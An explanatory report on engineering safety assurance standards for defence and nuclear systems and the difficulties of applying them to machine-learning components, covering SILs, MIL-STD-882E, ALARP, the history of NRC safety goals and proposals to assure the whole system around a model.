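# Safety assurance standards for machine learning in defence and nuclear applications

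## How safety is defined and argued for weapons and nuclear plant

Safety assurance standards are the rules and guidance that the maker, buyer or operator of a dangerous machine uses to show, before anyone relies on it, that its risk is acceptably low. Armed forces apply them to missiles, aircraft and submarines, and nuclear regulators apply them to reactors and sites that handle radioactive material. Engineers developed most of these standards for hardware and for software that people write line by line, so they are poorly suited to machine learning (ML), the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) in which an algorithm derives a system's behaviour from data.

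There is still plenty of interest in using machine learning. NCC Group's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the firm's Adelard consultancy for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), lists candidate uses such as finding anomalies in inspection images, predicting when a component needs maintenance and driving nuclear material around a site. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) discusses autonomous weapons and software that supports commanders' decisions. All of these need assurance, the work of producing justified confidence that a system meets its requirements.

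### Safety, hazard, risk and reliability

ISO/IEC Guide 51, which international standards committees consult when they write safety provisions, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk here combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Nothing is absolutely safe on this definition. A machine is safe if its risk stays below the level somebody has decided people should tolerate.

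A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm to people, the environment or critical assets. Examples are an armed warhead on a ship's deck and a reactor core losing its coolant. The harm may come at once, as in an explosion, or over years, as with a toxic release. Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, point out that AI developers often use "safety" to mean something else, such as how well a model follows human intentions. This report uses the word in its engineering sense.

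Reliability differs from safety. It is how consistently a system does what its specification requires, and a reliable system can be unsafe because the specification can be wrong. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) gives the example of a rule that a vehicle shall not pass a red traffic light. A driverless truck that always obeyed this rule could still cause problems if the signal stuck at red or a police officer was waving traffic through.

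A system can also be unreliable but safe. A reactor protection system that shuts the plant down on a false alarm every month is unreliable, but each failure leaves the reactor shut down, which is the less dangerous state. Engineers call this failing safe. It works only where a safe state exists. An aircraft in flight has none, and an air-defence system that switches itself off under uncertainty leaves the ship exposed. The Institution of Engineering and Technology observes that a society insisting on fully predictable, fail-safe technology everywhere would have no air travel.

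A single accuracy figure for an ML model, such as 99% on a test set, is of little use to a safety engineer because it leaves out which errors make up the other 1% and what state the plant or weapon is in after them.

### From a hazard to a signature

The work starts with hazard analysis, in which a team asks, for each function of the system, what would happen if it deviated from what the designers intended. One common method uses a list of prompts: none, too much, too little, too early, too late, opposite. For example, applying "too late" to "start the emergency coolant pump" reveals a hazard. Another method, the fault tree, works backwards from an accident to the combinations of component failures that could cause it.

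Each hazard then needs a risk threshold, the level above which someone must act and below which the risk may be accepted. Khlaaf and Myers West distinguish this threshold, which engineers measure against, from risk tolerance, which is how much risk a society or a person will withstand. The nuclear industry's numerical limits go back to Cold War debates about how much risk the public would accept.

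The engineers then divide the task of staying under the threshold among safety functions, which exist to reach or hold a safe state. For each function they work out a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when needed. IEC 61508, the basic international standard for functional safety, sorts these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs).

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | In plain terms |
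|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | fails less than once in 10 demands |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | fails less than once in 100 demands |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | fails less than once in 1,000 demands |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | fails less than once in 10,000 demands |

These bands apply to functions that are idle most of the time. For a function in constant use, such as flight control, the standard sets parallel limits on dangerous failures per hour.

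Suppose the tolerable frequency of a fatal pressure vessel rupture is 0.00005 a year, or once in 20,000 years. Pressure reaches a dangerous level 0.1 times a year, and each time a shutdown function must act to prevent rupture. The number of ruptures per year equals the number of these demands per year multiplied by the probability that the function fails on demand. That probability can therefore be at most 0.00005 / 0.1 = 0.0005, or one failure in 2,000 demands, which corresponds to SIL 3.

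The failure probability required of the shutdown function depends on the rest of the plant. If the plant also has an independent relief valve that fails one time in ten, the shutdown function can fail ten times as often, on 0.005 of demands, which is SIL 2. The valve must be independent because one faulty sensor feeding both devices would disable both. The Institution of Engineering and Technology warns that an AI component outside the safety system may increase the number of demands on it. If a new AI controller let the pressure climb once a year instead of once a decade, the same shutdown function without the relief valve would need a failure probability of 0.00005, which is SIL 4.

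For hardware, engineers can estimate such figures from records of how parts wear out. For software they mostly cannot, and supporting even the SIL 3 figure by direct testing would take thousands of demands without a failure. In practice, engineers use the level to choose development methods. The Institution of Engineering and Technology describes it as a mapping between levels of risk and engineering judgement about which techniques control them. A company that offers SIL 3 software is mainly claiming that its engineers worked in the way experts expect for SIL 3. This claim is less certain than the precise figures suggest, which matters when people ask what would count as the equivalent for a neural network.

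Defence engineers gather evidence about a system through test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it does its job in real conditions. The trials can themselves be dangerous, because crews may be using the equipment for the first time or deliberately testing its limits. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Acquisition Safety Policy* (2024) therefore requires a separate safety case for the trials.

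A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. It starts from a top-level claim, such as "this vehicle is safe to use on this range with these crews". Narrower claims about each hazard support that claim, and analyses, test results and procedures support the narrower claims. MOD requires the case to show that the equipment is safe in its actual operation, not just that it could be safe or would be safe in an unrealistic situation. The case covers people and procedures as well as equipment. Work on it begins before the design exists and continues until disposal.

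In British defence, the Senior Responsible Owner, the official accountable for the programme, signs off the safety case report at the main decision points during procurement. Once the equipment enters service, the User, who is responsible for its safe operation, takes over the safety case and signs it off. Either may hire specialists or contractors to write it but remains accountable for it.

### The American matrix

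The US military signs off on safety differently. Its standard practice for system safety, MIL-STD-882E, rates each hazard by severity and probability. Severity runs from catastrophic (a death, a permanent total disability, or a loss of $10 million or more) through critical and marginal to negligible. Probability runs from frequent to improbable. A grid combines the two ratings into a risk level. The figures in the left-hand column are the standard's own examples and apply over the life of a single item.

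| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (0.1 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (0.01 to 0.1) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.001 to 0.01) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (0.000001 to 0.001) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under 0.000001) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

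The one-in-a-million threshold came from the munitions field, where it simply "seemed" out of reach, according to 2005 conference slides from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA).

The risk level determines who may accept the risk. Under the Pentagon's instruction on engineering defence systems, DoD (2020), a program manager can accept a medium or low risk. A serious risk goes to the program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs, and a high risk goes to the acquisition executive of the military service or agency, or of the whole department. A representative of the equipment's users must formally concur before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. The risk must be accepted before people, equipment or the environment are exposed to the hazard. No risk level is prohibited outright, so a commander who urgently needs a weapon with a high-risk hazard can have it if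 a senior enough official accepts the risk.

MIL-STD-882E assesses software by its degree of control over a hazard rather than its probability of failure, because past records cannot supply that probability for code that has never been run. Software that can cause a catastrophe on its own, with no time for anyone to intervene, requires the most work. Its requirements, architecture, design and code must all be analysed, and it must undergo in-depth safety testing. An ML model can easily fall into this category, but analysing its code may show little, because the code is a generic routine for multiplying matrices and the model's behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers.

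The Pentagon has known about the gap for some time. A speaker at a 2023 NDIA conference said that the standard had no guidance on AI or ML and was under revision. According to slides from NDIA (2024), a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, not all of them necessarily about AI. The slides also mention a possible successor, 882F. As of May 2026, a local Air Force supplement, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (Department of the Air Force, 2026), still referred to 882E.

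### ALARP and the two legs

British law adds a duty that the American grid lacks. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974, whoever creates a risk must reduce it to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Even below the threshold, the duty-holder must keep adding protection until the next measure would cost grossly more than the reduction in risk is worth.

MOD starts from recognised good practice, meaning the measures that the safety regulator would normally expect for similar equipment in a similar setting. Where that does not settle the matter, the programme compares the sacrifice a measure requires, which may include time and military usefulness as well as money, with its safety benefit. The comparison is deliberately weighted towards safety. For example, if a guard would avert harm worth £1 million over the life of a machine, the programme would probably have to fit it at a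 price of £1.5 million, but almost certainly not at £100 million. Prices in between are open to argument because the law sets no fixed multiple.

MOD also ranks safety measures, from most to least preferred: removing the hazard, replacing it with something less dangerous, engineering controls that keep people away from it, changes to how people work, and protective equipment. On that ranking, an automatic device that blocks a model's bad outputs would count as an engineering control. Telling an operator to monitor the model ranks one level lower, as a change to how people work.

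A risk can be ALARP and still be too high if no practicable measure remains to reduce it but wider society would not accept it. MOD therefore asks for separate findings that the risk is ALARP and that it is tolerable.

The British nuclear industry has a further requirement for computer-based systems, because nobody can simply measure the reliability of good software. The justification must have two parts. The first is production excellence, a demonstration that the makers did every stage well, from the first specification to the commissioned system. The second is a set of independent confidence-building measures, in which people other than the makers examine the finished product thoroughly and judge whether it is fit for its purpose. A careful process is expected to leave few faults in the product, and an outside examination does not depend on the makers' own account of their care. The consultancy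 NCC Group says an AI system on a British nuclear site would need both parts, and thinks both would be difficult to provide.

### What breaks with machine learning

Hardware fails partly at random, as when a relay corrodes or a pump seizes. Software does not wear out. It fails because somebody made a mistake in the requirements, design or code, and it will fail every time it gets the same input in the same state. Engineers call these failures systematic and deal with them by looking for the mistakes. They trace each requirement to a part of the design, then to lines of code, and then to a test. For the requirement "shut the valve above 150 bar", a reviewer can find the line that does this and test it at 149 and 151 bar. Nobody needs to test every pressure, because the reviewer can read the line.

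With ML, the difficulty starts with the requirement, because nobody can write down, for every possible image, whether it shows a person. NCC Group points out that someone who could state the right answer for every input could probably write an ordinary program instead of using ML. Engineers instead write something like "identify humans in the image" and collect examples, which become the real specification. If the examples differ from what the designer had in mind, for instance because they include no people lying down or none in protective suits, the model learns what the examples show rather than what the designer intended.

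Ordinary specifications also have holes, as the traffic-light rule shows, and the Institution of Engineering and Technology concedes this. It argues that in conventional software, an investigator can trace observed behaviour back to the requirement behind it and so find the missing case. A model's outputs come from statistics, so it may be difficult even to identify the case that somebody forgot. This seems to me a large difference of degree.

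Tracing fails for a related reason. No single part of a trained network implements a given requirement. Engineers can still apply the old methods to the software that runs the model, for example to prove that it will never crash, but this doesn't show whether the model will detect the person.

A fixed model's failures are, in principle, as systematic as any program's, because in a given state it makes the same mistake on the same input. But nobody can describe in advance which inputs will trigger mistakes, so the practical course is to treat failures as if they were random and estimate how often they happen. Engineers have good methods for random failures, but many of those methods, including fault trees, trace a system failure to the failure of a particular component, and here there is no such component. Testing has a similar weakness. Two images that differ by a few pixels can get different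 answers, so success on two inputs is weak evidence that the model will succeed on the inputs between them.

The last difficulty is that faults are harder to repair in a model than in conventional code. A programmer can fix conventional code by changing a few lines, testing them, and re-running a limited set of older tests to check that nothing else was affected. To fix a model, developers alter the data or the learning method and train it again, which can change its output on any input, including those it handled correctly before. A model retrained to detect people in fog may become worse at detecting them in snow, so all the testing has to be repeated.

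Machine learning weakens both parts of the nuclear approach, production excellence and independent examination. Production excellence needs an agreed notion of good practice, but ML methods are experimental and change quickly. Even a settled standard would help less than it does for ordinary software, where a standard works by having each stage catch the mistakes of the stage before. Independent examiners can do little with a trained model except feed it inputs and look at the outputs. NCC Group concludes that, except in the simplest applications, an AI component cannot currently match the reliability of conventional software. This is the judgement of experienced assessors, not a measured result. The ALARP test may still favour using a model that removes more risk than it adds, provided the total risk stays tolerable.

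### Fixed classifiers, learning controllers and foundation models

How serious the problem is depends on the kind of system. A fixed classifier, such as a model that sorts weld images into sound and suspect, does not change after training, so a test result from last year still describes the same model. Its task is narrow, and its inputs come from known equipment. However, a new camera or a new kind of weld may lead to images unlike the training data, a problem known as drift, so operators have to keep monitoring the inputs.

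A controller that keeps learning during operation, such as one that adjusts coolant flow as it gathers experience, loses that stability because the system running the plant is no longer quite the one that passed the tests. Its safety case would have to show that every change the learning could produce is safe. NCC Group regards this as infeasible in most cases, and its analysis assumes models that stop learning before deployment. The Institution of Engineering and Technology is less strict and suggests regular automated re-testing against the original pass criteria, along with a risk assessment that engineers update as the component changes. Re-testing would detect a decline in performance only on the cases in the test set.

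Foundation models, of which large language models are the main kind, usually have fixed weights, like the weld classifier, but their generality makes them harder to assure. A company trains one on a very large body of general text and images, with no particular plant or weapon in mind, and customers then adapt it to tasks the company may never have heard of. The input can be any sentence an operator might type. The output can be fluent and wrong, and NCC Group does not think developers can generally remove this tendency, so the surrounding system has to detect and correct the errors. The buyer may also be unable to see the training data, which is the nearest thing an ML system has to a specification. A safety case always covers a stated use in a stated environment, so the developer of a general model has none to pass on. Whoever puts the model into a control room or a command post has to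 define the use and argue for its safety, with much less knowledge of the component than the builder of the weld classifier has.

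## The case for holding AI to existing risk thresholds

Any argument that a model is safe enough for a control room depends on a risk limit that someone has chosen. Khlaaf and Myers West hold that society must choose this limit through legislatures, regulators and public debate, and that engineers then show whether a particular system stays within it. They argue that this order has broken down for AI because the companies that build the models also decide how much risk from them is acceptable.

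*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical method for certifying AI systems, divides the work in the same way. The first stage is a public decision on the acceptable failure rate. The paper argues that engineers cannot make this decision and that companies should not make it through self-certification. No major jurisdiction had made such a decision by April 2026.

The argument of Khlaaf and Myers West runs roughly as follows:

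1. A risk threshold settles how much harm people will have to bear, so the public should have a say in it.
2. No public process has produced thresholds for AI.
3. AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have filled the gap with standards of their own, which they defend by pointing to a race with China and to speculative risks of human extinction.
4. Those standards are vaguer and weaker than the ones that nuclear and defence engineers already use.

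They conclude that introducing AI on these terms will make weapons, command systems and infrastructure less safe. Governments should keep the established thresholds in force for these systems and set up bodies to agree on thresholds for AI.

### Starr's reasoning about risk

The first premise draws on Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped develop the Hiroshima bomb and later worked on commercial reactors. He thought Truman was right to use the bomb. Khlaaf and Myers West mention this to show that a man deeply involved in one arms race could still set limits, using reasoning very different from the arms-race reasoning now common in AI.

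In 1969 Starr used accident statistics to estimate how much risk people accept. He assumed that their behaviour reveals this, so he compared the deaths that various activities cause with the benefits they bring. He concluded that people accept roughly a thousand times more risk when they choose an activity, such as skiing, than when the risk is imposed on them, as it is on people who live near a power station. The death rate among skiers is therefore a poor guide to how much risk a reactor may impose on its neighbours.

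*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975), a commentary on Starr's results, compares this method with asking people in surveys. The choice of method matters because a family that stays next to a chemical works only because it cannot afford to move reveals little about what risk it finds acceptable. Starr recognised that imposed risk raises a question of fairness. He later proposed that people near a nuclear station should receive benefits in return, and that the operator should count these as a running cost.

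Starr also distinguished two ways of adding up harm. On the societal scale only the total matters, so 365 people who each lose a day to injury count the same as one person who loses a year. On the individual scale each further day a person loses counts for more than the one before, so it is worse for one person to lose the whole year. Starr thought that autocratic governments and military organisations rely too heavily on the societal scale, while democracies mix the two. Engineers now use the terms a little differently, with individual risk meaning one person's yearly chance of death and societal risk meaning the chance of an accident that kills many people at once.

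An engineer can calculate the risk on either scale but has no special authority to say which scale is right. Starr therefore thought that a technologist's job in a democracy ends with estimating the risk. He saw it as a sign of autocracy when experts also decide whether the risk is acceptable. That goes too far as a general rule, since many democracies let unelected central bankers set interest rates. But those bankers work under a mandate from a legislature, and AI companies have no such mandate to decide how many deaths are tolerable.

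### Starr's numbers

Starr (1981), in *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, proposed two limits on the yearly chance that a nuclear plant kills any one person. The upper limit was 10⁻⁴ (one in 10,000), which he equated with the ordinary risks of living. The lower limit, a target for designers, was 10⁻⁸ (one in 100 million). He wanted the gap between them to absorb the uncertainty in calculating a plant's risk.

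Khlaaf and Myers West quote the lower figure as "10⁻⁸ (0.1 deaths/yr/million)", but a risk of 10⁻⁸ across a million people comes to 0.01 deaths a year. The abstract of Starr's own article contains the same error. Starr probably meant 10⁻⁸. *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, Solomon and Nelson's 1982 survey for the RAND Corporation, lists his target as 10⁻⁸ and describes his two limits as a factor of 10,000 apart. Solomon and Nelson also doubted that so wide a gap was useful. A plant could be thousands of times more dangerous than the target and still be under the upper bound.

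Starr's position fits awkwardly with criticism of industry, because he wanted to rely heavily on electricity companies' self-interest. By 1981 he was at the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for those companies. A utility whose reactor melts down loses a very expensive asset, so he expected utilities, in many cases, to want more safety than the public would demand. The regulator would add rules for features that protect the neighbours but not the plant, such as the containment building, and check that companies followed good practice. This reasoning applies poorly to AI, because the developer of a general model does not lose a comparable asset when a customer's system fails.

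### How the nuclear goals came about

Khlaaf and Myers West treat the Cold War nuclear limits as a model of public decision-making, but the historical record is more mixed. Much of it is in *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history by Hossein Nourbakhsh for the expert committee that advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors.

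In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress required "adequate protection" of the public and left the regulator to decide what that meant. For about two decades, regulators set no numerical limit on overall risk. They required designs that could cope with assumed severe accidents and judged each plant on that basis. Nobody had a method for calculating the total risk of an American reactor until the government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

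The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 prompted the advisory committee to recommend numerical goals that May. According to Solomon and Nelson, the committee also wanted Congress to give its views on them. In October 1980 it sent the commission a trial set. Comparing nuclear power with coal, the committee estimated that pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt hours, roughly a year's output from a large reactor, and proposed that a nuclear plant should cause at most 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same electricity. It also gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once.

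The NRC then held two workshops in 1981, in Palo Alto and Harpers Ferry, with people from industry, universities and public interest groups. It published a draft policy for comment in February 1982. The draft's supporting report was numbered NUREG-0880, and at least one of the *Comments on NUREG-0880* rejected any attempt by the NRC to define acceptable risk. The commission revised the draft in 1983 and tested it for two years, during which nobody could use the goals to license a plant or contest them in the commission's hearings. The commissioners adopted the final policy in August 1986.

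Under that policy, nuclear plants should add no significant risk to anybody's life and health. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a plant accident should be no more than one-thousandth of the risk of death from all other accidents. If other accidents killed one American in 2,000 each year, for example, the plant could add one death a year for every two million people. The test for cancer uses the same fraction and applies to people within ten miles.

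The table compares this with the main proposals of the time. Each figure is the yearly chance of death for one person near a plant.

| Source | Figure | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory committee, 1980 | 1 in 1 million | goal for early death of the most exposed person |
| Advisory committee, 1980 | 1 in 200,000 | upper limit for the same |
| Atomic Industrial Forum (trade body), 1981 | 1 in 100,000 | limit on individual risk |
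| Starr, 1981 | 1 in 100 million | target for designers |
| Starr, 1981 | 1 in 10,000 | upper bound |
| NRC, 1986 | one-thousandth of other accident risk | goal for prompt death within a mile |

Solomon and Nelson reviewed about 90 criteria from the previous ten years and found proposals that differed by orders of magnitude on equally plausible grounds. The proposed limits on the yearly chance of a reactor core melting ranged from 1 in 2 million to 1 in 220. Some reactors then operating met certain criteria and failed others. A few proposals had no stated basis. Solomon and Nelson called the whole process of choosing a criterion "highly subjective", which fits Starr's view that calculation alone cannot produce a limit. This subjectivity also makes it hard to believe that the experts were merely writing down what the public had already decided.

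Even the final policy has less force than a fixed limit. The NRC meant it as a guide for judging regulations. *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001), a paper by the commission's most senior staff official, describes it as "not a regulation", although it had influenced regulatory decisions.

### Did the public set the old limits?

Khlaaf and Myers West say that the United States set its thresholds largely through "broad democratic deliberations", in which they include regulators and expert consensus. For nuclear power, "democratic" overstates the public's role. Congress delegated the decision, engineers drafted the thresholds, and the public could comment. The last round of changes came from a staff review, and the staff and the advisory committee commented again before the commissioners decided. Industry took part throughout. *Bounding the Black Box*, which argues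 for a public process for AI, attributes aviation's limit of one in a billion to expert consensus.

Still, the nuclear companies did not choose their own risk thresholds. An official body published drafts with its reasons, heard objections and answered to the president and Congress. The AI companies write their own rules without a comparable process. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores developers' plans for managing severe risks, gave one developer 0% both for consulting the public or regulators about how much risk to tolerate and for explaining any departure from other industries' norms. This difference is enough to support the first three premises, which depend more on accountable decision-makers than on a vote.

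The military half of the precedent is weaker. The Pentagon issues MIL-STD-882E itself, its one-in-a-million threshold began as an impression in the munitions field, and only officials and the equipment's users have a say in accepting a risk, not civilians who might be near the weapon. There is also some tension with Starr, who grouped military organisations with autocracies in how they weigh harm. Khlaaf and Myers West do not discuss this. They defend the military standards mostly on their track record rather than on democratic grounds, saying that the standards have long kept defence systems safe and dependable, which may well be right.

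American reactors ran for years before anyone set a numerical safety goal, but early regulators could still demand conservative designs built on engineering they understood. Machine learning has no agreed good practice of that kind yet, so the reactor history is a weak precedent for fielding AI before setting a numerical goal.

### Safety revisionism

Khlaaf and Myers West use "safety revisionism" to mean replacing established safety methods and terms with vaguer ones that keep the old names. Their main example is the word "safety", which AI developers often apply to a model's alignment with human intentions or to limits on its capabilities, although a model could do well on both and still misread a sonar trace.

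They compare this with aviation, where a regulator certifies a particular aircraft design against stated requirements and has no test for vehicles in general. Similarly, a high score on general puzzles is poor evidence that a model can be trusted with target acquisition or command and control. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) draws the same contrast in milder terms. In aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Developers of the most advanced AI models mostly use capability thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of ability. These thresholds are a proxy for risk and do not specify how likely or severe a harm would be.

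The worry is that an official responsible for a weapon will see a familiar term, assume the usual work was done and approve the system. Khlaaf and Myers West also dispute what developers mean by "safety case" and "red-teaming". Their evidence that revisionism has already affected defence comes mainly from Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate foundation models for military use. They say the task force chose capability evaluations over established defence methods and ended in a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

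This shows that the Pentagon took a different route and gives fair reason to be suspicious of the results. It does not show that any fielded system is more dangerous than it would have been under the older methods, because nobody has compared the two. Older habits of caution had not disappeared either, since the Navy's chief information officer advised against using commercial language models for operations because of their security weaknesses. The fourth premise is well supported as a criticism of the developers' documents, but the conclusion that critical uses are becoming less safe, though plausible, is still mostly a prediction.

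### Do thresholds for AI exist or not?

AI can be held to existing risk thresholds even though it has none of its own, because the thresholds apply to the system it is part of. A reactor's shutdown function has a required failure probability regardless of how it is built. If it is built with a neural network, the requirement stays the same, and the difficulty is producing evidence that the function meets it. Khlaaf and Myers West make the same point when they write that foundation models "are no exception" to the established frameworks.

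Other uses have no existing threshold to adopt. No earlier standard limits how often software may put the wrong person on a list of suspected fighters, for example. *Bounding the Black Box* makes a similar point about emergency response and medical triage, where people used to rely on instinct and there is neither an accident record nor any social agreement from which to derive a failure rate. The public process would have to create that agreement. Khlaaf and Myers West want new bodies that bring together civil society, legislatures and the judiciary, and they accept that setting thresholds can take years or decades. They do not say what a commander should do in the meantime about a use that has no limit. The cautious reading of their position is that the commander should refuse the use until the public decides, which military planners would find very hard to accept.

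Some people propose that an AI system is safe enough if it does as well as the average human. Khlaaf and Myers West reject this because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than humans do.

### When the machine is meant to kill

A limit on deaths makes sense for a nuclear plant, which is supposed to harm nobody, but not for a missile, which is supposed to kill. The usual solution is to count only unintended harm, such as when a warhead explodes in storage or a missile turns back on its crew. MIL-STD-882E already does this for ordinary weapons.

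Targeting is harder, because the intended and unintended harm come from the same act. Khlaaf and Myers West say that tests of military technology should serve to prevent casualties while maximising the destruction of intended adversaries, within international humanitarian law, the law that governs the conduct of war. On that basis, misidentifying a civilian as a combatant is a hazard, and one can set a limit on how often it happens. But under the law, commanders must also judge for each attack whether the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, and a failure rate fixed in advance can inform that judgement but not replace it.

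The nuclear formula does not transfer. It allows a plant to add one-thousandth to the accident risk that people already face. If a ministry applied this rule in a war zone, the permitted harm would rise with the danger civilians were already in, which is perverse. The order of work could still transfer, with somebody accountable setting the limit first and engineers then trying to show that the system meets it. Khlaaf and Myers West leave the limit itself open, saying that governing bodies must decide "to whom safety is afforded" and whether human rights law or the law of war applies.

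### AI that only advises

In many military uses, AI does a supporting task, such as translating an intercepted call or suggesting a target, and a person decides whether to act. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves insist that AI is a support or automation function, not a weapon. They use this claim to reject comparisons between AI development and the nuclear arms race, but it could also seem to exempt advisory systems from weapon safety limits.

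Supporters of existing thresholds argue that AI advice feeds into decisions to kill, and that errors accumulate on the way. Suppose one model transcribes a call, a second translates it and a third matches the speaker to a name, each with 90% accuracy. If the errors are independent, the name is right only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), but the officer sees a single answer stated with confidence. Khlaaf and Myers West cite press reports that Israeli forces have used foundation models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza. They also cite a report of an algorithm that estimated how many civilians were in an area from nearby mobile phone data, without accounting for phones that were switched off or children without phones. Although the algorithm fired no weapon, such an undercount would make a strike seem less dangerous to civilians than it was.

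The US standard MIL-STD-882E already grades software by how much control it has over a hazard, so a program that only advises needs less rigorous assurance than one that acts alone. The lower requirement makes sense if the person receiving the advice has the time and independent information to catch a mistake. An officer who reads a translated transcript but knows no Arabic cannot check it or tell that something is wrong, so in that case the advisory system should arguably face the same requirements as one that acts alone.

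## The nuclear regulators' case for assuring the whole system around the model

Khlaaf and Myers West want a model to meet the limits already in force for any system it becomes part of. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, has been working out what that would involve. Its research and trials suggest that engineers should put less effort into proving the model reliable and more into designing a plant that stays safe when the model is wrong. A site operator could then use an AI component even if nobody can show that it is as reliable as conventional software, provided the remaining risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

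The case for assuring the whole system is not yet official policy. Most of the reasoning comes from NCC Group. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), a companion study by the same consultants, proposes what should happen next. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) covers trials with nuclear companies and carries a disclaimer that it does not represent a formal regulatory position. According to ONR, research has so far found no suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, but there are signs that careful design of the surrounding system may be enough in some applications.

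### Why the argument moves away from the model

NCC Group doubts the reliability of AI components because they lack a specification and because testing them has limits. Testing is limited partly by labour, since a qualified person has to look at every weld image to decide the right answer, whereas a script can generate a million pressures and work out whether a valve should shut at each one. Developers also often take their test set from the same collection as their training data. If every image in that collection came from one X-ray machine, the test will not reveal problems with images from a different machine. NCC Group does not estimate how much less reliable a typical AI component would be than conventional software, so an operator cannot simply add a margin to cover the difference.

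The consultants therefore apply the safety case to what they call an AI-modulated system, meaning the whole arrangement of people and technology in which an AI element shapes what happens. They avoided the more common "AI-enabled" because it assumes that the AI is a benefit before anyone has shown this. For weld inspection, the system would include the X-ray equipment, the model, its supplier, the people who labelled the training images, the screen the inspectors read and the inspectors themselves. Whoever accepts it into service would judge it against the requirements for the whole system, so a good score for the model alone would not be enough.

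Assuring the whole system does not remove the model's unpredictability, because the hazard analysis still has to cover failures that nobody can list in full. NCC Group suggests cataloguing AI "pathologies", unwanted behaviours such as hallucination or drift, with the causes and visible symptoms of each. A classifier doesn't hallucinate, but it can learn the wrong feature, such as the hospital's name printed on an X-ray instead of signs of the disease. Other pathologies have no visible symptoms, because a plausible wrong answer looks like a right one.

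The catalogue is still a research proposal. This is a weakness in the whole-system approach, because engineers can protect the plant from the model's mistakes only if they have some idea what those mistakes could do to it. The weakness is less serious when the model has few ways to affect anything, which is why the consultants pay so much attention to how much the model is allowed to do.

### Four levels of autonomy

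NCC Group sorts AI uses into four levels.

| Level | What the AI does | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | supplies facts for a person to interpret | finding plant documents | an omission is harder to notice than an error |
| Advice | suggests an action that a person must accept | pointing out a person on a security camera | the operator may be unable to check the reasons for a suggestion |
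| Limited control | acts within a narrow scope, with a person able to veto | moving one actuator up to a preset limit | noise on a sensor can make the output swing back and forth |
| Full autonomy | plans sequences of actions across connected systems | a vehicle that chooses its own route | nobody can list every possible action |

At the highest level of autonomy, a monitor usually cannot tell whether a planned sequence of actions is correct, so it can only react once the plant has entered an unsafe state. NCC Group expects full autonomy to be limited to uses that have no safety significance or have firm external constraints, such as a robot working in an enclosed space.

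Adelard rates the lower levels, information and advice, as generally low risk but warns that either could be high risk if it misled operators about a critical decision. The risk depends largely on whether the operator has the time and knowledge to notice a mistake. A company may be buying the AI so that less skilled staff can do the work or the same staff can do more of it, and either would weaken the operator checks that the safety case relies on.

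### The three claims, and the one about tolerance

An operator who wants to use AI can make three kinds of claim about a hazard, according to NCC Group:

1. The rest of the system can tolerate the AI's failure without a hazard arising.
2. The AI could cause a hazard, but other equipment or people will prevent it.
3. The AI could cause a hazard, but it removes greater risks than it adds.

A system will normally need different claims for different hazards. The claim that the plant tolerates failure is the simplest to argue because nobody has to detect the AI's mistakes.

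The whole system is easiest to assure when the AI has no safety function. It is harder when a model analyses a safety system's logs but cannot operate the system. The operator may act on the model's diagnosis, so a safety case that examines only the technical connections would miss that the model can affect safety through the operator's decisions.

The claim becomes more useful when the AI controls something but every output it could produce is safe. NCC Group gives the example of a model that optimises plant settings within a fixed range. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model tunes a cooling loop by choosing the water's inlet temperature and flow rate. The water must remove 2,100 kilowatts of heat and leave below 90°C. Its temperature rise equals the heat divided by the product of the flow rate and the specific heat of water, 4.2 kilojoules per kilogram per degree. At 20 kilograms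 a second, the rise is 2,100 / (20 × 4.2) = 25°C.

| Inlet temperature | Flow (kg per second) | Outlet temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 20°C (normal) | 20 (normal) | 45°C |
| 35°C | 20 | 60°C |
| 20°C | 8 | 82.5°C |
| 35°C | 8 | 97.5°C |
| 35°C | 10 | 85°C |

Engineers who checked the extreme of each setting separately would allow an inlet temperature of 35°C and a flow of 8, because either is safe while the other setting is normal. Together they break the limit. The engineers have to show that every combination is safe, which they could do here by raising the minimum flow to 10. The outlet is hottest when the inlet is hottest and the flow is lowest, so checking that combination covers the whole range. In a more complicated plant, the worst combination might lie somewhere in the middle of the ranges and take much more work to find.

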